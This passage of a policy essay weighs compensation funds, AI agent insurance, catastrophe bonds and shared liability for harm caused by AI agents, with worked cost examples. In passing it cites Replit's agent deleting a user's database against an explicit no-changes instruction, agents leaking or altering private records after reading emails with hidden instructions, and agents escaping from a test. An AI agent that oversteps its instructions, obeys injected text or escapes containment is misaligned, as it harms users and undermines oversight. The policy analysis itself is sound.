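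This works only if the claim is cheap to decide. The vaccine programme's overheads are between 75 cents and $1.20 for each dollar that victims receive. At that rate, the fund would spend another $1,400 to $2,300 on the photographer's claim. A fund for small losses therefore needs simple rules that rarely require a lawyer.

Quick decisions also attract false claims. The photographer may have told the agent to buy the laptop and then changed her mind. Suppose there were no log, the fund let claimants keep what they had bought, and it audited one claim in ten. A liar would gain $1,900 nine times out of ten, so the penalty for a false claim caught by the audit would have to exceed $17,100 to make lying unprofitable. Few courts would impose a penalty that large over a laptop. Taking back the goods is a better safeguard because it removes most of the gain.

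Claims for deleted data are harder to check. A business could exaggerate the value of its records or blame an agent for a deletion that an employee made. A signed log of each step the agent took would help establish who deleted the records, but not what they were worth.

Some losses are partly the claimant's own fault, as when a user ignores a warning or gives an agent far more access than it needs. The fund could reduce the award in such cases, or require claimants to keep backups, as Karnow suggests. A strict backup rule would give businesses a reason to protect themselves, but it would shut out many of the small businesses that most need the fund.

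A minimum claim of $100 would exclude isolated small losses, which hardly matters, but it would also exclude a million people whom an agent overcharged by $8 each. The developer's records could identify all of them, so the fund should be able to order refunds for everyone affected without waiting for individual claims.

### Ten thousand claims at once

Suppose a faulty update makes a popular agent delete records at 10,000 small businesses, which lose an average of $60,000 each. The claims total $600 million, but the fund holds $150 million.

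The fund can investigate the update once and publish its findings. Each business then has to prove only that it was running the agent at the time and how much it lost. This is an advantage over 10,000 separate lawsuits, and unlike a class action, it does not require a judge to agree that the businesses' cases are similar enough.

Finding the money is harder. The fund could pay every business 25 per cent of its loss at once, much as the international oil funds made partial payments after the Prestige spill. If it then recovered $100 million from the developer and passed it on, the businesses would have received about 42 per cent of their losses. A levy that raised $50 million a year would take seven more years to cover the remaining $350 million, even if nobody else made a claim in the meantime.

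The fund could charge developers more after the accident. Erdélyi and Erdélyi warn that such charges come when contributors may already be in financial trouble. That is a serious problem in a banking crisis, but less so when one developer's product has failed and the others are healthy. A government loan, repaid from later levies, could get the money to the businesses sooner, but taxpayers would still carry the risk that the industry shrinks before repaying it.

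### Harm with nobody to sue

A fund is most useful to victims whom better liability law could not help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI harm is hard to trace to specific design choices. Sometimes the victim can identify the responsible company, but it is bankrupt. In other cases, a stranger has downloaded an open-weight model, removed its safeguards and disappeared. An ownerless agent of the kind Lopez imagines would also leave the victim with no one to collect from.

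Tracing agents may become easier. In November 2026 the Linux Foundation, which supports open software projects, launched the Agent Name Service project. According to Lopez, it aims to help people find out who is behind an agent, as domain names and security certificates do for websites. It resembles Karnow's registry but doesn't provide compensation. However, someone who wants to avoid liability has no reason to register an agent, and the ownerless agent Lopez imagines might have started on a teenager's laptop.

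Paying these victims should weaken deterrence only slightly, because they had no solvent, identifiable defendant to sue. The exception is the developer of an open-weight model, who might be held strictly liable. If a fund paid for all the harm from misuse, that developer would have less reason to consider the danger before publishing the model. The fund could charge the developer a fee on release, but the amount would be largely a guess, because nobody can know how many copies people will run or what they will do with them.

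Motor insurance already has funds for victims in this position. The EU requires every member state to have a body that compensates victims of uninsured and unidentified vehicles, within the limits of compulsory insurance. In Germany, insurers contribute to the fund according to the number and types of vehicles they cover. If the driver of an uninsured car is found later, the fund can try to recover its money from them.

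Funds for victims of uninsured drivers work because most drivers have insurance, so their insurers can share the cost of harm caused by the few who do not. Without a duty to insure AI agents, there would be no comparable group of insurers to charge. The fund would have to charge developers and deployers directly, including those whose agents had harmed nobody.

Victims would also find it harder to prove what harmed them. A pedestrian with a broken leg usually knows that a car was involved, but a company with corrupted files may be unable to tell whether an AI agent, ordinary malicious software or a human intruder was responsible. A fund that paid only for harm caused by agents would have to refuse a business that human hackers had ruined in the same way, but a fund that covered both would become a fund for cybercrime. The Dutch fund for victims of violent crime shows that a state can compensate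 victims of unknown criminals, but it requires serious physical or mental injury.

European motor rules are strictest about property damage, the kind of loss that agents usually cause. A member state may refuse to pay for property damage by an unidentified vehicle unless the same accident also seriously injured someone. The restriction is meant to prevent fraud, because anyone with a dented car could blame a driver who drove away. The owner of a corrupted database could just as easily blame an agent that can't be traced. A fund for untraced agents should therefore probably begin with injuries, and with large losses for which independent investigators have found evidence that an agent was involved.

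### Would a fund make developers careless?

Haykel warns that a fund could create moral hazard and make careful firms subsidise riskier ones. Basing part of each developer's contribution on the claims against it reduces both problems, and the theory roughly indicates how large that part must be.

Take the developer whose $400,000 check on deletions prevents $600,000 of harm a year. Suppose it is one of twenty firms of equal size. A share *Z* of its levy depends on its own claims, and the rest depends on the industry's average. The check then reduces its levy, in dollars, by

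600,000*Z* + 30,000(1 − *Z*)

With a flat levy, *Z* is zero and the saving is only $30,000. The check pays for itself when *Z* is at least about 0.65, so roughly two-thirds of the levy would have to depend on the developer's own record. If only half of the victims claimed, the saving would be $300,000 at most, and the check would not be worthwhile at any value of *Z*. A simple claims process therefore helps to prevent harm as well as to compensate victims.

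Experience rating works poorly for rare disasters, because a developer can have a clean record until the accident. A right of recourse, which lets the fund recover its payout from the developer, gives the developer more to lose. Erdélyi and Erdélyi note that recourse also brings back much of the cost and delay of litigation, and that critics of no-fault schemes see little practical difference between recourse and litigation. The victim still avoids the delay. The fund would have to deduct from the developer's claims record any amount it recovered, or the developer would pay twice for the same accident.

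Developers will object to paying a levy if victims can still sue them for everything. Haykel suggests that an AI scheme could allow lawsuits only above a threshold, as no-fault car insurance does. This seems a good compromise. The photographer would lose almost nothing if she couldn't sue over $2,000, because a lawsuit would cost more than that. But the developer of the faulty update should still face lawsuits over a $600 million loss. Haykel also raises the possibility of immunity for developers that pass outside audits and join a fund. That would be riskier, since an audit can be out of date within weeks.

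Political neglect, which left the vaccine programme's awards frozen and let the oil spill tax lapse, may be harder to design against. A statute could raise awards with inflation and reset the levy each year to match recent claims. But developers would then have a strong reason to lobby for a shorter list of covered harms, which would reduce their payments as effectively as a lower rate.

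## Could insurance cover the everyday harm agents do, and would it make them safer?

Private insurers revise their prices every year, so their terms are unlikely to stay fixed for decades as the vaccine programme's awards have. But insurers can also refuse to cover a risk, and during 2026 many American insurers secured the right to do so for AI risks.

### What insurers cover at the end of 2026

Most businesses that use AI agents have no insurance policy that mentions them. If an agent causes a loss, the business has to claim under a general liability, professional liability or cyber policy that the insurer wrote for other risks. Insurers call this silent cover. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to agents was silent in March 2026, and that insurers had not priced it. Their paper is a plan for building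 an AI insurance market. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up in the business, and some co-authors work for established insurers and brokers, so they would gain from such a market.

Insurers have begun to close this gap by excluding AI. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, published an optional clause, effective 1 January 2026, that lets insurers exclude generative AI from their general liability policies. The clause defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data and has "the ability to create content or responses", so it applies to agents built on language models as well as to chatbots.

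W.R. Berkley's proposed exclusion is broader and bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from a Washington research institute, points out that an allegation alone would let the insurer refuse a claim. Our software company could therefore lose its cover because the clinic blamed the agent, even if a failing disk had deleted the records.

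More than 60 insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, and state regulators have approved over 80 per cent of such requests. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers are among the companies that have filed. But an insurer can file an exclusion without applying it. AIG says it has no current plans to apply its own, so the number of filings probably overstates how many insurers have withdrawn.

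An analysis adapted from work by the insurance broker Aon compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of corporate policy. Only 13 of the 112 combinations offered full cover, and another nine offered limited cover. These figures overstate the gaps, because a business needs only one suitable policy for each risk. General liability policies mainly cover injury and physical damage, so exclusions in the software company's professional and cyber policies are a greater risk to the clinic.

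A few insurers now sell policies that name AI risks. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026. Munich Re did its own evaluation of a mortgage-screening tool and insures the tool's performance. Beazley's underwriters ask how a customer governs its AI before they offer cover. Other policies cover invented answers, leaked data or copyright claims.

The highest limits on these policies are $25 million to $50 million per customer. A $50 million policy would easily cover the clinic's $100,000 loss, but only a twelfth of the $600 million that the faulty update cost 10,000 small businesses. Many businesses will have much lower limits, because some insurers add AI cover to an existing policy and cap it separately.

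*Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) predicts that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated and that cover will grow as cyber insurance did. CSIS is more pessimistic, because AI fails three of the nine tests that insurers traditionally use to decide whether a risk is insurable. One reason is that insurers cannot see how their customers use AI. Abraham and Sharkey's prediction seems more likely for everyday losses, because insurers already know roughly what it costs to recover a database or replace a clinic's lost bookings, even if they don't yet know how often agents will cause such losses.

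### How an underwriter would price an agent

An underwriter decides whether to insure a customer and what to charge. Trout and colleagues propose this formula for an agent:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the average cost of an incident, probability is the chance of an incident per task, and exposure is the number of tasks. The next three terms adjust the price for the agent's design, the industry it works in, and the chance that many customers suffer losses at once.

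Suppose our software company runs its appointment agent for 400 clinics, and the agent performs 5,000 tasks a year for each, or 2 million in total. Tests suggest that it destroys records once in every 10 million tasks, at an average cost of $100,000, so the expected loss is $20,000 a year. The underwriter takes off 20 per cent because the agent asks for confirmation before deleting anything, then adds 25 per cent because medical records are sensitive and another 20 per cent for accumulation, which brings the figure to $24,000. If the insurer keeps a fifth of the premium for its costs and profit, the company pays $30,000 a year, or $75 per clinic.

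A $30,000 premium for $1 million of cover would be at the top of the usual range for technology companies' professional cover, which Trout puts at 0.3 to 3 per cent of the policy's limit. Without the confirmation step the premium would be $37,500, so the company has a reason to keep the step if it costs less than $7,500 a year.

The underwriter can estimate severity from ordinary claims, because a lost database costs much the same whether an agent or an employee deleted it. The insurer can find out how bad an incident could get by paying for red teaming, in which testers try to make the agent do damage. Exposure is also fairly easy to measure if the model's provider shares usage figures. These would show how much work the agent does, as a tracking device in a car shows how far someone drives.

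Probability is much harder to estimate. Trout and colleagues suggest running the agent through realistic tasks and counting its failures, but detecting a rare failure takes a huge number of tasks. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent destroys records less than once in 10 million tasks, a tester would need to run about 30 million tasks without such a failure. At one cent a task, that would cost $300,000, ten times the premium.

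Testing only the dangerous requests would be far cheaper. If one task in a thousand involves deleting something, and the agent destroys records only during those tasks, 30,000 tests would give the same assurance for $300. But agents sometimes fail on requests that a tester would not consider dangerous. Replit's agent, for example, deleted Jason Lemkin's database after he had told it to make no changes.

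Access rights are easier to check. The rule of two, a security guideline, allows an agent at most two of three powers: reading material from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and either communicating with outsiders or making important changes. An agent with all three can read a malicious email and act on it by leaking or altering private records. Our clinic's agent probably has all three, since it reads patients' messages, sees their records and changes their bookings. An underwriter could refuse cover until the company divided the work between two agents, or insist that a person approve important changes.

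An underwriter would also want to know who is responsible for the agent, whether that person can explain its safeguards, and how quickly the company could restore an earlier version. Data on past incidents would help too, but public databases rarely record what an incident cost. Agents can also fail unnoticed, because they may keep producing plausible but wrong results.

All this information goes out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete without help is doubling roughly every four months. An annual policy could therefore outlast the agent the underwriter assessed. AIUC's safety standard, AIUC-1, requires new performance tests every quarter to keep up.

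### When one model's failure hits every customer

Insurance normally works because customers have accidents at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 2 per cent chance of a $100,000 loss in a year. It should expect 20 claims totalling $2 million. If the losses are independent, the total will rarely exceed $3 million.

Now suppose all 1,000 businesses use the same model, and the model has a 2 per cent chance each year of failing for everyone. The expected loss is still $2 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and owes $100 million about once every 50 years. It must charge enough to hold capital for such a year, or limit what it covers. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that leads to "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

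Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80 per cent of the models that businesses buy access to, according to Trout and colleagues. They think this concentration is less dangerous because each company offers several models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a rival's model ready as a backup. A backup helps when the main model stops working, but it cannot restore records that the main model has already deleted.

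For now, insurers mostly keep limits low and exclude failures that originate in the underlying model. To enforce this exclusion, the insurer must show that the model caused the loss, not the software company's settings. It may have to rerun the agent's instructions on the model alone and examine every outside tool the agent used. The clinic hoped insurance would spare it an argument over the logs, but the software company and its insurer would then have the same argument.

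Another dispute is whether a faulty update that harms 10,000 businesses counts as one event or 10,000. If the losses total $600 million and the developer's policy pays up to $50 million per event, a ruling that there was only one event would leave $550 million uninsured. After the September 11 attacks, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the World Trade Center's two towers was one event or two. A policy for agents could avoid some of these disputes by specifying that losses from the same update count as one event.

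### An insurer that pays first

Britain has designed compulsory insurance for machines that act without a human operator. Its Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 builds on the existing duty to insure a car. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer is directly liable to the victim. The victim has to show that the car caused the damage, but not that the owner was careless or that the car had a defect. After paying, the insurer can claim from anyone else liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer.

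The Act also gives owners a reason to look after the software. If an owner makes changes the policy forbids, or fails to install an update they should know is critical to safety, the insurer must still pay an injured stranger. But it can then recover the money from the owner, as far as the policy allows. It can also refuse to pay for the owner's injuries.

A similar law for agents could require deployers to carry insurance for harm to outside victims. Suppose the imaging centre loses $12,000 because the clinic's agent cancelled the forty scans. The centre sends its booking records and the agent's messages to the software company's insurer, which pays the claim and then examines the log. If the software company had switched off a confirmation step that the insurance policy required, the insurer could bill the company. If a fault in the model caused the cancellations, the insurer could seek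 the money from the developer.

The developer's contract with the software company caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. That cap should not bind the insurer, because under the British rule the insurer takes the place of the victim, the imaging centre, which never agreed to the cap. But the insurer would also inherit the weaknesses in the imaging centre's case. Many courts reject claims for lost income alone, so the insurer might recover nothing. It could still charge deployers more for using that developer's model, and the developer might then lose customers.

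Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, warn that insurance probably won't make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause unless they are also legally liable for it. The British Act avoids part of this problem by making the insurer liable. But it covers only injury and damage to property, so a similar law would not help the imaging centre. A law for agents would have to cover lost income, perhaps with a limit for each victim, and stop insurers from rejecting a victim's claim because the underlying model caused the loss.

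There is little experience to show how well this would work. The British government had not listed any car as self-driving under the Act by the time Parliament revised the system in 2024. Cars are also much easier to regulate than agents, because they have number plates and a crash is usually obvious. The imaging centre might not know which company's agent had cancelled its scans. A law could require agents that contact other businesses to identify their deployer and its insurer.

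### Did cyber insurance improve security?

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. The government hoped insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and charge less to companies that took them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that the market grew but did little to improve security, and they expect the same of AI insurance.

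Insurers mainly used long questionnaires to ask whether a company encrypted its data, installed updates regularly, had a plan for responding to an attack, and used multi-factor authentication. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. A company could truthfully answer yes even if some of its old accounts required only a password. To find that out, the insurer would have needed a technical inspection, which cost money and might have sent the customer to a less demanding insurer.

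Insurers also lacked good data. Companies left many attacks unreported, and attackers changed their methods when targets improved their defences. A surge in ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, most insurers set prices by a company's revenue and industry, so better security hardly lowered the premium.

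The way insurers handle claims could also keep lessons hidden. After an attack, a cyber insurer often provides a lawyer to manage the response and bring in outside investigators. The lawyer has reason to worry that customers suing the company will obtain the investigators' report and use it to prove negligence. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, accepts that these lawyers have sometimes stopped investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked. This makes the company harder to sue, but its staff may never learn how the attackers got in.

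The British model might reduce this problem for agents. An insurer that must pay whether or not its customer was careless has less reason to hide the cause, and it needs the evidence if it wants to recover money from the developer. The developer would still have a reason to keep its own records out of the case.

Insurers have helped spread safety lessons from claims in medicine. From the 1980s, American malpractice insurers gave researchers access to closed claims against anaesthetists, and doctors who adopted the resulting safety practices received premium cuts of 15 to 25 per cent. Trout and colleagues report that anaesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better drugs and monitoring equipment probably account for some of the improvement, and the anaesthetists' professional society ran the claims project.

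Trout argues cyber insurers have recently improved too. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses and broadly agree on some precautions that every customer must take, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also gives insurers some of the credit for making multi-factor authentication standard. This is evidence that an insurer can raise security by refusing careless customers, even when it can't price small differences between the rest. But insurers didn't widely require multi-factor authentication until ransomware had cost them a great deal.

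The figures on losses are suggestive but not conclusive. Trout and colleagues compare loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers spend on claims and legal defence, among the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups. The gap between the best and worst quarter of these insurers widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread. They attribute the gap partly to better selection of customers and better security advice. However, they ranked the insurers by loss ratio, so luck alone would produce a gap. An insurer can also lower its ratio by charging higher premiums.

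They also cite a German survey in which cyber losses rose by about 70 per cent over four years among insured businesses, compared with 250 per cent across the economy. But businesses that buy cyber insurance may already have been more careful.

Trout adds that even a premium that does not depend on security would discourage companies from running too many agents. But like a levy on each task, it would not reward a company for making each agent safer.

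### When does insurance reduce harm?

Trout does not claim that insurance always makes companies safer. If a company already has the right incentives, insurance can only weaken them by taking over some of its losses. Insurance reduces harm on balance only if something else is making the company too careless, and if the insurer does enough to correct that and to offset the moral hazard its own policy creates. The answers for everyday harm by agents are mixed:

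| Condition | Does it hold for everyday harm by agents? |
|---|---|
| Companies cannot pay for the harm they cause | Often for small deployers, rarely for the largest developers |
| Customers' choices do little to reward safety | Yes for outside victims; partly for customers, who can leave after a bad experience but cannot easily compare agents beforehand |
| Managers overlook the danger because it is rare | Less than with catastrophes, since deletions and mistaken payments are already familiar |
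| Companies underinvest in safety research that would also help rivals | Probably, and insurers could share what they learn from claims |
| The insurer can observe how careful the customer is | Partly, through tests and logs that soon go out of date |
| Each policy is large enough to justify close inspection | Rarely |
| The law makes clear who is liable | Not yet |
| Criminals do not cause most of the losses | Probably, though attackers can hijack agents with hidden instructions |

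The best reason for compulsory cover is still that some small deployers cannot pay for the harm their agents cause. The biggest obstacle is that the policies are small. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million. An insurer that earns $30,000 from our software company cannot pay an engineer to spend a month examining that company's agent.

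Automatic monitoring could make supervision affordable. Trout cites an American study in which drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30 per cent safer. These drivers were already safer than average, so the result may not apply to those who would refuse monitoring. An agent's model provider already holds much of the data an insurer would need, but the insurer could also want to sue that provider. Insurers should therefore get logs from the deployer as well.

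Trout thinks insurance has more potential to reduce harm from catastrophes than from small, frequent accidents, and cites research on pollution. Insurance for routine pollution sometimes seemed to make companies more careless, while insurance for severe pollution seemed to reduce it. But Trout counts a study of Michigan's fuel tanks as evidence about severe pollution, even though the average leak cost $125,000. That is close to our clinic's loss and far below the $100 million at which Trout's classification of catastrophes begins. The Michigan study suggests that insurance can reduce fairly ordinary harm when insurers can see what makes a customer dangerous. With AI agents, insurers might be able to see this from an agent's permissions and backups, if they check them often enough.

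Workers' compensation is another example of insurance for everyday harm. Trout notes that workplace injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after American states had made employers responsible for injuries. Insurers' inspectors and engineers helped, but machinery was changing too, so the fall does not show how much the insurers contributed. Insurers were nonetheless willing to inspect workplaces for risks much smaller than a nuclear accident.

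Trout expects a broad insurance requirement with low limits to achieve little for AI, and prefers a narrow one aimed at catastrophes. Trout predicts that under a broad requirement, insurers competing for customers in a new market would charge too little and wait to learn about the risk from claims, while the largest AI companies would use captives, insurance companies they own. The prediction about price competition is plausible, but a law could require a few basic precautions, such as backups the agent cannot delete, before any insurer may offer cover. Captives seem less of a problem for everyday harm, because a developer that can afford to cover its agents' accidents still pays for them itself.

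## Who would pay for a catastrophe caused by AI?

The largest insurance policies that now cover AI risks by name pay at most $50 million. A catastrophe that did $100 billion of damage would cost 2,000 times as much, and some past disasters have cost more. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at $125 billion and the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Friedman suggests that someone could use AI to do more damage to infrastructure than Katrina did, or to spread a virus deadlier than Covid-19.

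### How much money is there?

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars in mid-2025, according to Trout, and could probably pay a $20 billion judgment. Younger companies are in a weaker position. OpenAI, for example, had revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024, and Trout cites an estimate that it lost $5 billion that year. To pay such a judgment, it would probably have to raise money from investors just after a disaster had frightened them.

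Insurers could add less than their size suggests. American property and liability insurers hold about $1.1 trillion of capital above what they expect to owe, but that capital also has to cover hurricanes, fires and car crashes. Airlines and nuclear operators buy the largest policies, which pay a few billion dollars each. A few companies hold several such policies, but Trout estimates that no company could buy more than $20 billion of cover in total. Existing policies also almost always exclude warlike acts, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure, which are among the most likely forms of AI catastrophe.

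The first large loss from AI could make insurance against it even scarcer. Insurers lost $32.5 billion in the attacks of 11 September 2001 and then limited or stopped their terrorism cover. Lenders often require terrorism cover, so major building projects stalled until the government intervened. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could reduce economic output by several trillion dollars if insurers withdrew in the same way. None of the designs below would compensate people for a general recession.

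### A narrow mandate with high limits

Trout would require only the few frontier AI developers to buy insurance. Each would need a policy of about $2 billion or more for catastrophes that the law names, such as chemical and biological attacks or the collapse of a power grid. The insurer could not exclude these catastrophes from coverage. It would need a high financial rating and could not be the developer's captive insurer.

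Suppose a court holds a start-up liable for $100 billion after its agents disable a power grid, and the start-up can raise $10 billion. Its insurer pays the first $2 billion, apart from any deductible. The start-up then pays its $10 billion and goes bankrupt, and the remaining $88 billion falls on the victims or the state. The law professor Gabriel Weil would prefer insurance to pay only after the developer has exhausted its own assets. The victims would receive the same total, but the developer would pay more for a smaller accident.

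The insurer would monitor the developer and could refuse to renew its policy. Trout expects the insurer to model possible disasters in advance, because a single claim could cost $2 billion, which would make learning from claims ruinously expensive.

Cover on this scale doesn't exist yet. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might sell several hundred million dollars of it, at 6 to 10 per cent of the policy's limit per year. Probably no one would sell cover above $500 million. At the same rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Trout therefore wants the government to encourage developers to form their own insurer, and to threaten them with a joint underwriting association if they don't. In such an association, regulators make existing insurers share a risk that none of them wants. Trout expects the association's premiums to be higher.

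A $2 billion policy would give the start-up only a weak financial incentive to prevent the disaster. Suppose the start-up has a one in 500 chance each year of causing the $100 billion disaster, and a safety measure would halve that chance. The measure would save the public an average of $100 million a year. It would save the start-up $10 million a year on its own assets and, if the insurer priced the risk perfectly, another $2 million in premiums. A company that cared only about money would not spend more than $12 million a year on the measure.

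Trout partly accepts this, having concluded that a shortage of assets is not the industry's main problem. Developers are racing for market share, their safety research also helps competitors, and their founders tend to be overconfident. Trout guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. If that is right, a premium of $200 million would not change their behaviour either. The mandate would influence developers mainly through the insurer's power to refuse cover, since a developer without cover could not legally operate.

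### An insurer that the developers own

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes that the frontier companies form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. It would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and pool money for safety research. All three authors work for AIUC, so they have a commercial interest in how this market develops.

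Trout described the mutual more fully in January. It would be a non-profit, its premiums would depend on each member's risk and level of activity, and no member could control its board. Developers could lend it engineers, which would help because insurers and governments have few people who understand the newest models. After a disaster, the mutual would pay up to the policy's limit and the responsible member would owe the rest. The other members' premiums would probably rise, which gives members a reason to watch one another.

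A new mutual would start with little money. If five developers each paid $200 million a year, it would collect $1 billion a year, so it would take two years to collect enough for one $2 billion claim and twenty years to reach $20 billion. Until then, its members would have to put in capital, buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers) or promise to pay more after a loss, as the owners of American reactors do.

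Trout says that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers making an industry safer involve mutuals. Friedman points out that many of the largest American law firms insure one another although they compete fiercely. These precedents are encouraging, but people mostly remember the mutuals that worked, and law firms do not risk causing $100 billion accidents.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors have more money than insurers, and some already take on hurricane and earthquake risk through catastrophe bonds. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes a similar bond for AI. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets, and the developer pays the investors a yearly fee, called a coupon. If a defined disaster (the trigger) occurs, the entity releases the money for damages and the investors lose it. Otherwise, they get it back when the bond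 expires.

Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money a year on average. The coupon would be 10 to 14 per cent, which would cover this loss and add four to six times as much again because nobody knows the true risk.

A three-year bond with a principal of $100 million might be triggered by a power cut that is caused by the developer's model and affects a million people for a day. With a multiple of five, the coupon is 12 per cent, or $12 million a year. If there is no such power cut, investors collect $36 million in coupons and get back their principal. If the power cut happens just after the first coupon, they have received $12 million and lose the whole principal.

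Suppose the developer's agents escape from a test but do little damage, and investors decide that the risk has doubled to 4 per cent and want a coupon of 24 per cent on a new bond. An existing 12 per cent bond with one year left would fall to about 90 cents on the dollar, since a buyer who pays $90.30 and receives $112 earns 24 per cent. (This ignores interest on the safe assets.) The developer learns from the fall that its next $100 million bond will cost $12 million a year more unless it convinces investors that it has fixed the problem.

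This signal is useful but small. If the disaster would do $10 billion of damage, bringing the risk back from 4 to 2 per cent saves the public $200 million a year but the developer only $12 million. The bond would need to be about 17 times larger for the developer to save as much as the public.

The bonds' price can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. Reti and Weil acknowledge that an AI disaster would probably drive down AI companies' shares, so investors would lose money on the bonds and the shares at once. They suggest that some funds would buy the bonds and bet against technology stocks. They also argue that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would be a sign that the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. It might be, but investors could also avoid the bonds because the losses would come when their shares were falling.

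Reti and Weil would reward care between bond issues by adding to the coupon a surcharge that rises and falls with an independent safety index. No such index exists yet, but organisations that test AI systems for dangerous capabilities could supply much of the information for it.

The trigger is hard to design. A bond that paid only after a court award would match the harm closely, but investors and victims might wait years. A measurable event, such as the power cut, would allow quick payment but might miss the actual disaster. If the agents corrupted every hospital's records and left the grid alone, our bond would pay nothing. A trigger based on the whole industry's losses would avoid disputes over who was responsible, but a careful developer's bond could pay out because of a rival's mistake. Reti and Weil suggest a combination, in which a measurable event moves the money into escrow and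 a court's finding of liability releases it. That protects investors from false alarms, but it gives up most of the speed and does not help in a disaster that nobody listed.

If five developers each spent $10 million a year on coupons, the first bonds could provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Investors can lose no more than their principal, so the developer would still have to pay nearly all of a $100 billion loss.

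### Making rivals pay

Friedman's proposal, shared residual liability, could raise far more. If a frontier AI company caused a catastrophe, it would pay the victims until it had nothing left, and the other frontier AI companies would pay the rest in proportion to their riskiness. In American states, when an insurer fails, its competitors similarly pay its policyholders through a guaranty association.

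In our example, the start-up pays $10 billion and leaves $90 billion unpaid. If its four rivals have risk shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, they owe $36 billion, $27 billion, $18 billion and $9 billion. Halving the start-up's one in 500 chance of disaster would save the largest rival $36 million a year on average. That rival would have a good reason to share a safety tool with the start-up, or to complain if the start-up skipped its tests.

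This scheme is supposed to charge riskier companies more, unlike the American nuclear scheme, which charges every reactor the same amount. But Friedman suggests estimating risk from a developer's computing power, model size and AI revenue, which measure how big a company is and are a poor guide to how careful it is. A large developer with excellent safeguards could owe more than a reckless small one, and improving its safeguards would not reduce its share.

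A single accident could also bankrupt several companies. If the rival that owes $9 billion has only $5 billion, the other three must cover the remaining $4 billion or the victims will not receive it. State guaranty associations usually cap each insurer's yearly payment at around 1 or 2 per cent of its premiums. A similar cap would protect careful AI companies from ruin but could delay payment to victims for decades.

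Friedman is not sure that the responsible company should always have to go bankrupt first. The company might be close to an important safety discovery, or a foreign competitor might buy its assets. The law could instead require rivals to pay the damages above a fixed sum and treat their payments as loans that the responsible company must repay. This would weaken the bankruptcy requirement, which gives the company its strongest reason to be careful. It would also encourage every developer to present itself as too important to fail.

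The table compares the designs using the example of a $100 billion loss caused by a start-up that can raise $10 billion. It assumes that the mutual can offer $20 billion, the most Trout thinks commercial insurers could provide, and that the bond's principal is $500 million.

| | Who pays first | Who monitors | What happens above the limit | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-limit mandate | The insurer, up to $2 billion | The insurer | The start-up pays until it is bankrupt | $88 billion |
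| Mutual | The mutual, up to $20 billion | The mutual's staff and the other members | The start-up pays until it is bankrupt | $70 billion |
| Catastrophe bond | The investors, up to $500 million | The investors and the safety index | The start-up pays until it is bankrupt | $89.5 billion |
| Shared residual liability | The start-up, up to $10 billion | Rival developers | Rivals pay in proportion to their risk shares | Nothing, if they can all pay |

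A government could combine these measures. Friedman expects that insurance would only raise the point at which rivals start paying, and thinks developers facing this liability might form a mutual insurer to protect themselves.

The people behind these proposals also know one another's work well, so their agreement that more liability or insurance is needed does not come from four independent groups. Weil co-wrote Trout and colleagues' plan for an AI insurance market and is a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, where Friedman was a summer research fellow in 2025.

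### Insurers or auditors?

American lawmakers have shown more interest in auditors than in insurers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations to audit how they manage risk. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five such organisations. Approval from one of them would help a company in court.

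Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could choose whichever credit-rating agency would give their securities the best grade, and Weil expects AI developers to do the same with auditors. The government could withdraw the licences of lenient auditors, but to do that it would need the technical expertise it was relying on auditors to provide.

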